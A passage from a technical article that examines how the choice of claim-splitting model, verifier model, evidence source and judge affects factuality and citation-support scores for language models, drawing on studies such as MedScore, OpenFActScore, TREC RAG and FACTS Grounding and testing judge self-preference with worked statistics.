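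| Hallucinated | It adds to the original sentence or distorts it | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Incomplete | It has lost a condition or qualifier | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Incorrectly structured | It is an instruction, or sits inside "they said that..." | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Context-dependent | It contains a vague "they" or "this" | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | It repeats another claim | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| None of these | | 14 | 28 | 9 |

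A claim can have several faults, so the FActScore and MedScore columns each add up to more than the number of claims that method produced. Three answers are a very small sample, but the difference between 14 valid claims out of 75 and 28 out of 39 is hard to attribute to chance.

A faulty claim doesn't always lower the score. No medical textbook will support "I spoke to your doctor", but Huang and colleagues found that the verifier often accepted such claims when it compared them with the doctor's original response. It also accepted some overly general claims because they seemed to match many documents. A redundant claim makes the same verdict count twice, which can raise or lower the score.

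General-purpose pipelines have these problems too. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that VeriScore extracted bare song titles from a singer's biography and marked them as supported. In another biography, it counted "was a community leader" twice. Two annotators checked 300 of VeriScore's extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims.

### How the split changes the score

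Huang and colleagues ran the full comparison on 300 chatbot answers. GPT-4o-mini split the answers into claims for both FActScore and MedScore, so those two differed only in their instructions. VeriScore used a version of Mistral trained for the task. GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM, a medical model, checked the claims from memory, and Mistral Small 3 checked them against texts. The exact scores are now out of date, since all of these models are from 2024 or earlier except Mistral Small 3, which came out in January 2025.

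| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Answers with no claims | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Score: GPT-4o, from memory | 32.0% | 70.5% | 81.9% |
| Score: OpenBioLLM, from memory | 84.3% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Score: Mistral Small 3, doctor's response | 80.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Score: Mistral Small 3, medical literature | 45.3% | 63.0% | 65.2% |

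When GPT-4o verifies the claims, changing the splitting instructions from FActScore's to MedScore's adds 38.5 points to the score for the same chatbot answers. With OpenBioLLM as the verifier, the same change adds only 10.8. According to Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o rejects most invalid claims while OpenBioLLM accepts most of them, so a splitting step that produces many invalid claims lowers the score far more with GPT-4o. An evaluator who measures the effect of the splitting step with one verifier therefore can't assume it will be the same with another.

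VeriScore gives the highest score in three of the four rows. Huang and colleagues argue that it overestimates factuality because it extracts so few claims. But extracting fewer claims raises the score only if the missing claims were less likely to be supported than the ones that remain.

Extracting fewer claims doesn't necessarily make them better either. Huang and colleagues also tried Core, a filter meant to remove repeated and unfaithful claims. It discarded about 40% of MedScore's claims, but the valid share in the annotated sample rose only from 71.8% to 73.1%.

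The researchers chose Mistral Small 3 after a separate test in which three models checked claims from the doctors' responses against those same responses, so every claim should have passed. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 97.3%, Mistral 7B 98.4% and Mistral Small 3 99.5%. This test only measures wrong rejections, so a verifier that accepted every claim, supported or not, would have scored 100%.

### How fine should the split be?

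The average FActScore claim in this comparison had 10.3 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 12.8 for MedScore and VeriScore. Huang and colleagues call the shorter claims atomic and the longer ones molecular, because the longer ones keep some of the surrounding context. They favour molecular claims for medical advice, where a missing condition can change the meaning.

Splitting a sentence very finely can produce claims with nothing to check. Huang and colleagues also tried DnDScore, a 2024 method that splits a sentence and then adds context to each piece. From a sentence about keeping a swollen wrist raised, it extracted the claim "Your doctor emphasized something". Adding context changed this to "The doctor who is responsible for your treatment emphasized something", which identifies the doctor more clearly but still leaves out the wrist.

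Even without such mistakes, the size of the claims affects the statement-level rate. A claim that combines several facts has full support only if every one of them does. If a share q of the facts is supported, independently of each other, and each claim contains k facts, the support rate is q^k. Take two systems with 90% and 80% of their facts supported, and a perfect verifier:

| Facts per claim | System A | System B | Gap |
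|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 81.0% | 64.0% | 17.0 points |
| 3 | 72.9% | 51.2% | 21.7 points |

A parser that writes longer claims lowers both scores here and doubles the gap. The effect would be smaller if unsupported facts tended to occur together, because fewer claims would then contain an unsupported fact.

With a perfect verifier, the way the parser groups facts into claims would not affect the response-level rate, because an answer passes only if every fact has support. With an imperfect verifier, the rate also depends on the number of claims. Suppose an answer contains twelve supported facts and the verifier accepts 95% of supported claims, with independent errors. The answer passes 54% of the time if the parser makes twelve claims, 74% with six and 86% with three. This assumes that the verifier is equally accurate on long and short claims, but it may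 be less accurate on long ones. The earlier finding that some verifiers benefit more than others from splitting suggests that the best claim size depends on the verifier. A support rate is hard to interpret without the number of claims per answer.

### Unstable claim lists and answers without claims

The same parser can produce different claim lists from the same response. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* scored the same responses twice, the claim lists were identical for fewer than half of them. That is a strict standard, since most of the models' biographies yielded more than 20 claims and one difference is enough to break the match. It also doesn't show how much the scores changed. But because lists vary between runs, a new parser's lists will differ from the old one's in any case, and it is useful to compare that difference with how much the old parser's lists differ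 from each other.

Some pipelines also use the number of claims directly in the score. To reward detail, they combine precision (the support rate) with a form of recall, min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims and K is a target. If K is the median number of claims across the models in the study, it depends on which models are included and how finely the parser splits their answers. Changing only the pool of models raised K for biographies from 5 to 29, which lowered the untrained base model's combined score from 0.442 to 0.331 on the same responses.

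The scoring of answers with no claims can matter even more. One training method in the study, FAITH, left its model giving answers of a word or so, and VeriScore extracted no claims from most of them. Counting those answers as zero gave FAITH a precision of 0.101 on a set of general factual questions, below the base model's 0.618. Leaving them out raised FAITH's precision to 0.781. The ratio of 0.101 to 0.781 implies that only about 13% of its answers, or 32 of 248, contained any claims.

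The MedScore comparison also depends on how answers with no claims are counted. Huang and colleagues left them out, which gave VeriScore 81.9% and MedScore 70.5% with GPT-4o as the verifier. If the 14.7% of answers without a VeriScore claim counted as zero, VeriScore's score would be 69.9%, just below MedScore's. Neither rule is right for every purpose, because an answer without claims may be an honest refusal, a useless reply or a parsing error.

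The problem is larger on PUMA, a set of 10,067 answers from Yahoo! Answers. A version of VeriScore adapted for question answering extracted no claims from 53.7% of the answers, compared with 10.1% for MedScore. The two methods' average scores therefore cover quite different sets of answers.

### A case where the ranking held

Changing the model that splits answers into claims doesn't always change how the systems rank. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, studied biographies that mix up people with the same name. Their metric, D-FActScore, groups the facts that appear to describe one person and checks each group against a single Wikipedia page. GPT-3.5 originally extracted and grouped the facts. When OpenAI retired that model, Chiang and Lee repeated the work with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) on the same 300 paragraphs.

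| D-FActScore | ChatGPT | Tulu 13B | Llama 2 13B | First-to-last gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 extracts and groups | 96.3% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 9.9 points |
| ChatGPT extracts and groups | 92.8% | 88.6% | 87.1% | 5.7 points |
| Human evaluation | 92.1% | 83.2% | 78.4% | 13.7 points |

The order stayed the same, so Chiang and Lee's description of the results as almost unchanged is fair for the ranking, but the gap between first and last shrank by more than 40%. Nearly all of the change came from ChatGPT's own biographies, which lost 3.5 points when ChatGPT did the parsing, so there is no sign that it favoured its own writing. This was a mild test because the two parsers were closely related models from the same company.

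Their results for the ordinary FActScore, which skips the grouping, show why agreement between parsers is not enough to trust a ranking. Tulu scored 0.5 points above Llama with one parser and 0.3 points above it with the other, but human annotators put Llama ahead by 2.9 points. The annotators were judging facts that GPT-3.5 had extracted, so the reversal probably came from the verifier, which was the same in both automatic runs.

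## What happens when a different model checks the claims?

The most direct evidence comes from *OpenFActScore*, which had models recheck claims that people had already checked. The claims came from biographies of 183 people, written by the 2023 versions of InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. In the original FActScore study, human annotators corrected the list of claims and compared each one with Wikipedia. Four newer models with downloadable weights then judged the same claims using passages retrieved from Wikipedia, so only the verification step changed.

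| Who checked the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Gap, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% | 29.0 points |
| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% | 18.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 17.2 points |
| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% | 15.3 points |
| Qwen | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 9.8 points |

Replacing Qwen with Olmo as the verifier raises PerplexityAI's score by 29.8 points, slightly more than the 29-point gap human annotators found between the best and worst systems. All four verifiers rank the systems correctly, but they shrink that gap by between a third and two thirds. They might not correctly rank two systems that are only 3 points apart.

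Qwen's score for InstructGPT is almost perfect, at 42.8% against 42.5%. An evaluator who tested Qwen only on InstructGPT's claims would probably have trusted it, and would then have scored PerplexityAI 18.9 points too low. (The paper's prose gets the direction of some of these errors wrong, but the scores in its table are clear.)

The best verifier also depends on what it is used for. *OpenFActScore* adds up each verifier's absolute errors on the three systems, which gives 12.2 points for Gemma, 13.4 for Llama, 27.8 for Qwen and 55.6 for Olmo. Qwen's total error is half of Olmo's, but Olmo preserves more of the gap between the systems, so it would be the better of the two for comparing InstructGPT with PerplexityAI.

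Some of Qwen's trouble may come from the format of its replies. The software takes the first "True" or "False" in a reply as the verdict. *OpenFActScore* notes that Qwen wrote out its reasoning when splitting text into claims. If it also did so when checking them, the software may sometimes have taken a "True" or "False" from the middle of that reasoning as the verdict.

### Can one pair of error rates explain the scores?

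If a verifier accepts the same share of supported claims for every system, and the same share of unsupported ones, its scores rise linearly with the human scores. On that assumption, a line through Qwen's first and last scores implies that it accepted about 62% of supported claims and 28% of unsupported ones. The same method gives 97% and 45% for Olmo. Qwen's score for InstructGPT nearly matches the human score because, at that system's support rate, Qwen wrongly rejected about as many claims as it wrongly accepted.

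Three systems are enough to test whether a verifier's score rises in a straight line with the human score. The table below shows how much each verifier's score rises for every 10 points on the human scale, both below and above the middle score. If the relationship is a straight line, the two numbers are equal. The last column shows how far PerplexityAI's score falls below a line through the other two systems' scores.

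| Verifier | Rise from InstructGPT to ChatGPT | Rise from ChatGPT to PerplexityAI | PerplexityAI's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 7.1 | 5.5 | 2.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 points |
| Olmo | 7.2 | 3.0 | 5.4 points |
| Qwen | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 points |

All four bend the same way. *OpenFActScore* doesn't give the number of claims, so testing whether this is more than chance requires assuming one. With 5,000 claims per system and independent errors, the standard error of the shortfall would be between 1.1 and 1.5 points, depending on the verifier. Errors within one biography are probably correlated, because the claims often rely on the same Wikipedia article. If that doubles the standard errors, Olmo's shortfall is still 2.5 standard errors, and the other three are small enough to be chance.

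So a single pair of error rates describes Gemma and Qwen tolerably well, but it's doubtful for Olmo. The bend goes in the same direction for all four models, but they judged the same claims, so this isn't four independent pieces of evidence. The bend may have a shared cause, because the annotators could search Wikipedia freely while the models saw only the retrieved passages. If the retriever missed the right passage more often for PerplexityAI's claims, every verifier would underrate PerplexityAI, however accurately it judged the passages it was given.

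### How can scores correlate at 0.99 and differ by 23 points?

*OpenFActScore* also compares three complete pipelines on biographies by ten systems. Pipelines A and B are the two original FActScore versions, and InstructGPT splits the text into claims in both. ChatGPT does the checking in A. In B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model and a second method based on predicting masked words both have to accept a claim. The third pipeline uses Olmo to split and Gemma to check. Here are six of the ten systems, all from 2023 or earlier:

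| Evaluated system | Pipeline A | Pipeline B | Olmo and Gemma | Drop from A to Olmo and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 59.9% | 50.08% | 23.0 points |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 60.4% | 46.52% | 25.1 points |
| InstructGPT | 52.8% | 41.7% | 35.89% | 16.9 points |
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7% | 40.3% | 30.03% | 17.7 points |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9% | 36.9% | 29.05% | 9.9 points |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3% | 16.3% | 9.20% | 8.1 points |

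GPT-4's score drops 13.2 points between pipelines A and B, which differ only in the verification stage. It drops another 9.8 points with the third pipeline, but that pipeline changes both stages, so we can't tell from the table how much of the second drop is due to the verifier.

In the earlier comparison, Gemma checked claims that people had corrected, and it scored InstructGPT and ChatGPT a little higher than the annotators did. Here, with Olmo's claims, it scores them well below the annotators' 42.5% and 58.3%. Unless these biographies were harder to verify, Olmo's splitting probably caused much of the drop.

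*OpenFActScore* reports that the ranking of the ten systems stays the same. That holds between pipeline A and the new pipeline, but in pipeline B, ChatGPT is half a point ahead of GPT-4, a small difference that changes which system ranks first.

The reported correlations are correct: the new pipeline's scores correlate at over 0.99 with those of A and of B. But correlation measures how close the points lie to *some* straight line, and that line needn't be the one on which the two scores are equal. The best line here is roughly

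new score = 0.69 × score from A − 1.0

Multiplying every score by 0.69 wouldn't lower the correlation, but it would reduce a score of 73.1% by over 22 points and a score of 17.3% by only about five.

The correlation is also high because the scores under A range widely, from 17% to 73%, so a few points of scatter have little effect on it. The new scores are off the line by a little over one point on average, and by 3.2 points for Vicuna 7B, which is enough to matter when comparing systems that rank close together. For an evaluator choosing between Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 7B, Alpaca leads by 8.8 points under A but by only 1.0 under the new pipeline, even though the two pipelines' scores correlate at 0.99.

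*Judge's Verdict* (2025), a larger comparison of judges, found the same limit. Of the 54 models it tested, 36 correlated with human scores at 0.80 or higher. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a second test, which required their chance-corrected agreement with people to be within or above the range of people's agreement with each other.

### Accurate judges with opposite mistakes

The models in *OpenFActScore* are not the strongest available today, and newer ones can be far more accurate, at least on an easier task. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Each judge saw the question, Gemini's answer and the correct answer, and decided whether Gemini's answer was right. Each model was tested with three prompts and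 two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 designs. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and the worst design reached 92.7%.

High accuracy limits the damage. If a judge is wrong on 3.5% of the items, the measured share of correct answers can be off by at most 3.5 points in either direction, and only if all the mistakes go the same way. More generally,

net shift = error rate × (2 × leniency − 1)

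where *leniency* is the share of the errors that are wrong acceptances. At 50% leniency the errors cancel. Two judges with this error rate can therefore report scores up to 7 points apart.

The published error counts are enough to work out the shift for each model. These five cover the whole range:

| Judge | Accuracy | Leniency | Net shift | Leniency on near-agreement items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
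| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 97.2% | +5.6 points | 100% of 27 errors |
| GLM-5.3 | 96.7% | 86.8% | +2.5 points | 73% of 15 errors |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 69.4% | +1.2 points | 0% of 5 errors |
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9% | 43.2% | −0.3 points | 0% of 21 errors |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 41.1% | −0.8 points | 0% of 57 errors |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra differ by 1.5 points in accuracy but by 6.4 points in the score they would produce. The last column covers the 124 items on which at least 90% of the designs, but not all, agreed. On those items, every error by Gemini was a wrong acceptance and every error by three other models was a wrong rejection. GPT-5.5's 0% is weak evidence because it is based on only five errors, but GPT-5.6 Terra's is based on 57 and is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of Gemini's leniency may be bias towards a related model, since another Gemini model wrote the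 answers.

The prompt also affects the results. The longest of the three prompts lowered average leniency from 81.3% to 52.4% but barely changed accuracy. GPT-5.6 Terra's shift is +1.1 points with the shortest prompt and −2.8 with the longest. Gemini's stays near +5 or +6 with both, so the difference between the two models grows from 4.9 points to 7.7. Lowering reasoning effort made no real difference to accuracy or leniency.

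The 96.5% accuracy was measured mostly against the judges' own verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict of the 60 designs as correct wherever at least 90% of them agreed, and settled only the other 47 items by hand. All 60 designs agreed on 429 items, so none could be marked wrong on those, and a mistake shared by all ten models would go undetected. On the other 171 items, average accuracy was about 88%.

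Results on the 47 ambiguous items are very different from the rest. Pairs of designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of these items on average, and on 66% at most. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right on only a third of them, and its wrong acceptances would raise the measured share of correct answers by 62 points, compared with 4 points for gpt-oss 120b. These differences barely affect the overall score because the ambiguous items make up only 8% of the test.

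Anyone evaluating citations should worry about the share of ambiguous items, because it is likely to be larger than in this test. Comparing an answer with a known correct answer leaves little room for interpretation, but whether a long web page supports a loosely worded claim is often debatable. If the ambiguous share were 30%, with the remaining items divided as they were here, two models would disagree on about 12% of all items, up from about 4%.

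### A third of the labels, a few points of accuracy

An overall score can change little even when many individual verdicts change. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* regraded short answers from six versions of a Llama model, using gpt-oss-120b as the grader instead of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, up to a third of the labels changed, but accuracy rose by only 1.6 to 6.3 points.

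Accuracy can stay the same when labels change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The judges also had three labels to choose from (correct, incorrect and not attempted), and changing an answer from "incorrect" to "not attempted" doesn't affect accuracy.

| Version of the model | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 47.1% |
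| Untrained base model | 41.6% | 46.6% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 45.9% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 18.6% |

FactGRPO and FAITH, two of the five training methods in the study, show large losses under both judges. The order of the top two versions changes, but their scores are too close to rank them reliably under either judge. Some of the rise may come from excluding ungraded answers rather than from the verdicts. The newer judge left up to 58 of the 817 answers ungraded, and the study left these out of its rates. For the base model, counting 58 ungraded answers as wrong would lower the rate from 46.6% to 43.3% and remove most of the rise.

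On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the swap changed no version's accuracy by more than half a point. The size of the effect can therefore depend on the question set.

### How do models compare with people on citations?

The largest comparison of human and machine judgements about cited sources comes from TREC, a series of search-technology contests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), research groups submit systems that look up passages and write answers citing them. In 2024, NIST assessors and GPT-4o both judged whether the first passage cited for each sentence supported it fully, partly or not at all. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares the human and GPT-4o labels for 45 submissions.

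On 22 topics the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, which produced 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage judged by both:

| Label | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

The two models gave the same label to only 56% of the pairs. GPT-4o was about half as likely as the other model to find no support, and it used the middle label much more often.

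How much this changes the score depends on how partial support is counted. If only full support counts, GPT-4o's rate is 5 points higher than the assessors'. The difference is 11 points if partial support counts as half, as it does under the contest's rule, and 17 if it counts in full. TREC judges whole sentences, so partial support is common. A pipeline with only two labels has to give these cases one label or the other, and a new verifier may label them differently.

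Still, the submissions kept roughly the same order. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was above 0.79, so about nine in ten pairs had the same order under both judges. The 45 submissions form 990 pairs, so up to a hundred or so could be reversed.

One reversal affected first place. On 14 other topics, the assessors gave the top score, 79.3%, to a submission from the group IITD-IRL, and 77.2% to one from TREMA-UNH. GPT-4o gave IITD-IRL's submission 83.8%, which placed it fifth, and TREMA-UNH's 90.0%. The IITD-IRL system wrote fewer than five sentences per answer, so its score is based on about 67 sentences, and chance may explain much of the reversal.

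On those 14 topics the assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and exact agreement was 72%, compared with 56% on the topics where they couldn't. The different topics could explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that people who see a model's verdict tend to move towards it, as the doctors who checked SourceCheckup may have done.

When GPT-4o and a NIST assessor disagree, either can be wrong. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 pairs on which the two disagreed. For the topics that assessors had judged without GPT-4o's help, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of the cases and with the assessor in 31%. Some assessors had missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence or gave partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme.

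Llama 3.1 405B also agreed mostly with GPT-4o, and more strongly than the independent person did. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because the two models may share a tendency to choose "partial support". Both used that label for about half of the disputed pairs, while the person called half of them fully supported.

For the 2025 contest, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b (*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, 2026). They report that the new model agreed strongly with the NIST assessors on the ranking of submissions and that its average scores were close to the human ones, but that its scores on individual questions varied considerably around them. The questions and submissions also changed, so the two contests don't show which model is the better judge. In both years, though, averages over many questions were much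 more reliable than a score on one.

In another part of the 2025 contest, GPT-4.1 replaced the human assessors at a single step, deciding whether an answer fully stated each essential fact on a list that people had edited. The lists and answers stayed the same. Scores rose for all 20 submissions in the comparison, by between 3 and 16 points. The submission that the assessors had placed first went from 39% to 48% and the one they had placed second went from 37% to 50%, so the second overtook the first. These scores measure coverage, not citation quality, but the decision is much like a verifier's because both involve checking whether a text contains a given fact.

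### When the evidence changes

A verifier's verdict also depends on the evidence it is given. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* measured this by having the same verifier check the same claims from biographies twice, first against web search results and then against passages from the subject's Wikipedia article.

The support rate fell by about twenty points for the methods that write long answers. The untrained base model's rate fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, while nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web. So most of the claims that lost support are probably missing from the article, or from the part of it that the search returned, rather than false.

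The models' ranking also changed. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the base model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. With the same verifier, an evaluator could reach opposite conclusions about whether FactGRPO's training helped by changing the evidence source.

Some pipelines use the same model to check claims and to write search queries or pick out passages. Changing that model can also change the evidence, and the resulting shift can look like a difference in how strictly the models judge claims. Giving both models the same saved passages separates the two effects.

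Missing evidence only partly explains the low scores, because the verifier was also too strict with the evidence it had. Two annotators audited 300 of VeriScore's claims. Where they agreed with each other about the web results, they confirmed 97% of the verifier's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

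## Does a pipeline favour systems related to its own model?

SourceCheckup used GPT-4 to check claims from five systems, two of which were GPT-4 itself, with and without web search. *Self-preference* is a backbone model's tendency to score its own or related models' output higher than the output deserves. Related models include those from the same company and those trained on the backbone's output. Researchers often call a preference for models from the same company family bias.

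### Three explanations for a high score

Suppose a verifier gives a related system a support rate of 74% and an unrelated one 60%. The simplest explanation is that the related system's answers are better. A model good enough to serve as a backbone often writes good answers too.

The backbone may also miss errors that it would make itself. Suppose a page reports that 28.4% of men with two copies of the iron-overload variant have documented disease, and a system applies that figure to all men who carry the variant, including those with only one copy. A backbone that tends to overlook the same distinction is likely to accept the claim.

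The pipeline's model may also favour text in a style like its own. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), LLM judges give such text higher scores, in effect treating wording they are likely to produce as a sign of quality.

Missed errors, familiar style or better answers could each produce the 14-point gap, but only the first two are forms of self-preference. General leniency can also be mistaken for self-preference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment included only Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, so it can't show whether Gemini 3.7 Flash favours related models or is lenient with all models.

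### SourceCheckup's own-model check

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 for self-preference by comparing its verdicts with the doctors'. The two agreed on 88% of 284 statement-source pairs from GPT-4's answers and 89% of 100 pairs from Claude v2.1's, which was not a significant difference.

With samples this small, though, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide:

0.89 − 0.88 ± 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 284) ≈ 0.01 ± 0.07

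It runs from roughly −6 to +8 points, so the verifier could be noticeably less accurate on its own model's claims, or noticeably more accurate. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 284 pairs came from only 72 questions and errors within one answer tend to go together. (Wu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.14. A one-point difference between samples of these sizes gives about 0.8, which is no more significant.)

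A larger sample would narrow the interval, but an agreement rate still wouldn't show the direction of the errors. GPT-4 disagreed with the doctors on about 34 of its own pairs and 11 of Claude's. If the 34 were all wrong acceptances and the 11 were all wrong rejections, the verifier would have raised its own system's rate on the pairs the doctors checked by 12 points and lowered Claude's by 11, a 23-point bias despite nearly equal agreement. This is an extreme case, but even a quarter of that bias would matter when two systems are close.

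The two sets of pairs may also have differed in difficulty. The pipeline judged that 44% of GPT-4's working links supported no statement, compared with 65% of Claude's. Irrelevant pages are usually easy to reject, so Claude's pairs may have been easier to judge, and equal agreement on the two sets wouldn't show that the pipeline treated both models equally.

### The difference-in-differences test

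Counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately for each system would show directly whether a pipeline favours systems related to its own model, but this requires human labels for every system. Another test needs no human labels, only a second backbone from a different family. Both backbones score the same saved answers from two systems, one related to the first backbone and one related to neither.

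| | A's own system | Unrelated system |
|---|---|---|
| Score from backbone A | 74 | 60 |
| Score from backbone B | 68 | 58 |
| A minus B | 6 | 2 |

Backbone A puts its own system 14 points ahead, but B also puts it 10 points ahead, so much of the lead probably reflects better answers. A is also a little more lenient, since it gives the unrelated system 2 points more than B does. Subtracting that general leniency leaves

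excess = (74 − 68) − (60 − 58) = 4 points

This is a difference-in-differences, a method economists use to separate the effect of a policy from a general trend. Here it measures how many more points A gives its own system than B does, after subtracting the same gap for the unrelated system. It doesn't show whether this excess comes from shared errors or familiar style, or whether A is too generous to the system or B too harsh. If the second system is related to B, the excess is the sum of both backbones' self-preference. The test also misses any advantage from the questions a backbone writes, because the questions stay fixed.

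Reading the 4 points as self-preference requires an assumption: without favouritism, changing the backbone would move both systems' scores by the same number of points. That can fail even if each verifier has the same error rates for both systems. From the earlier formula for the observed rate, the excess would then be

excess = (J_A − J_B) × (p_own − p_unrelated)

where J is a verifier's Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) and p is a system's true support rate. If the related system really is better, the backbone with the higher index appears to favour it.

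All four scores in the table can arise this way without any favouritism. For example, the true support rates could be 76% and 60%. If A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.925, and B has a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.795, the scores are exactly 74, 60, 68 and 58. Comparing systems with similar support rates makes this problem much smaller.

The same result can occur when the two systems make different types of claims. Suppose A marks 10 percentage points more of the table-based claims as supported than B does, whichever system wrote them, and the two backbones agree on claims from running text. If tables are the source for 60% of the related system's claims and 20% of the unrelated system's, A scores the related system 6 points higher than B does and the unrelated system 2 points higher. The excess is again 4 points, even though A is only better at reading tables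 or more lenient with claims based on them. Running the test separately on table claims and text claims would give an excess of zero for both.

### Three judges on the same documents

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, suits this test because its three judges, all 2024 models, were also among the nine systems it scored. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the systems answer requests about a supplied document, using 860 public and 859 private prompts. The judges assessed each answer as a whole and accepted it only if the document supported every claim that needed support, so the score is a response-level support rate.

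| Evaluated system (public / private prompts) | Gemini 1.5 Pro judges | GPT-4o judges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2 / 89.8 | 76.0 / 73.2 | 83.6 / 83.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 / 88.0 | 71.7 / 75.9 | 79.2 / 77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 / 88.4 | 72.7 / 73.8 | 87.7 / 82.2 |

Jacovi and colleagues report that models rated their own outputs an average of 3.23% higher than other models' outputs. That comparison alone doesn't control for real differences in quality.

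A cleaner estimate uses Claude and GPT-4o as judges, with Claude as the related system and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the unrelated one. On the public prompts, the excess in Claude's favour is (87.7 − 72.7) − (83.6 − 76.0) = 7.4 points. On the private prompts, it is (82.2 − 73.8) − (83.5 − 73.2) = −1.9 points. If the verdicts were independent, each estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the public result would look significant on its own, but it doesn't recur on the private prompts. The benchmark's final scores also count answers that fail to address the request as wrong, and using those scores changes the private estimate from −1.9 to +2.6.

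The full table gives a more stable estimate. Each judge and each system appears once in the three own-model cells and twice in the other six, so subtracting the average of the six from the average of the three cancels differences in the judges' general leniency and the systems' general quality. The own-model average is higher by 2.1 points on the public prompts and 1.9 on the private ones. The margin of error for the two together is about 1.3 points, again assuming independent verdicts.

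A two-point difference is enough to reorder close systems. Gemini 1.5 Pro finished half a point ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet when all three judges' scores were averaged. But two points is small compared with the general differences between the judges, since GPT-4o scored these three systems almost 15 points lower than Gemini did. On a separate set with human labels, Gemini accepted 56% of the unsupported answers, Claude 45% and GPT-4o 32%. An evaluator who saw only the 90% that Gemini gave itself could easily mistake its general leniency for self-preference.

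*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) replaced the earlier judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which still differ in strictness. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini accepted 77% of 320 test answers and GPT-5 accepted 64%, while people accepted 79%.

### Two results close to zero

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with three newer models. Each model judged 511 answers per system and flagged those containing unsupported information, so a lower count is better.

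| Evaluated system | Flagged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Flagged by o3-mini | Flagged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 52 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 29 | 64 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72 | 105 | 110 |

Gemini flagged fewer of its own answers than any other judge did, but it was lenient with all three systems and ranked itself second, behind o3-mini. The other two judges ranked Gemini first. By the calculation used for FACTS Grounding, the models flagged about 2 fewer of their own answers per 511, a difference of 0.4 percentage points.

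The judging method may have contributed to this result. The prompt included other models' answers to the same task, along with the errors people had found in them. A judge with such examples can rely less on its own tendencies, so the result may not hold for a verifier that is given only a claim and a page.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* reports the other result, from its test of factual knowledge without documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers against known correct ones. Replacing it with a mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 did not change the rankings. This rules out only a bias large enough to change the order, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the panel's three models. A grader also has little room to favour related models when it checks answers against known correct ones.

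### What human scores add

If people have scored the same answers, an evaluator can adjust for quality directly. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. Three people rated each answer on six qualities, including faithfulness to the input, and the nine models rated the answers too. In simplified form, the analysis fits

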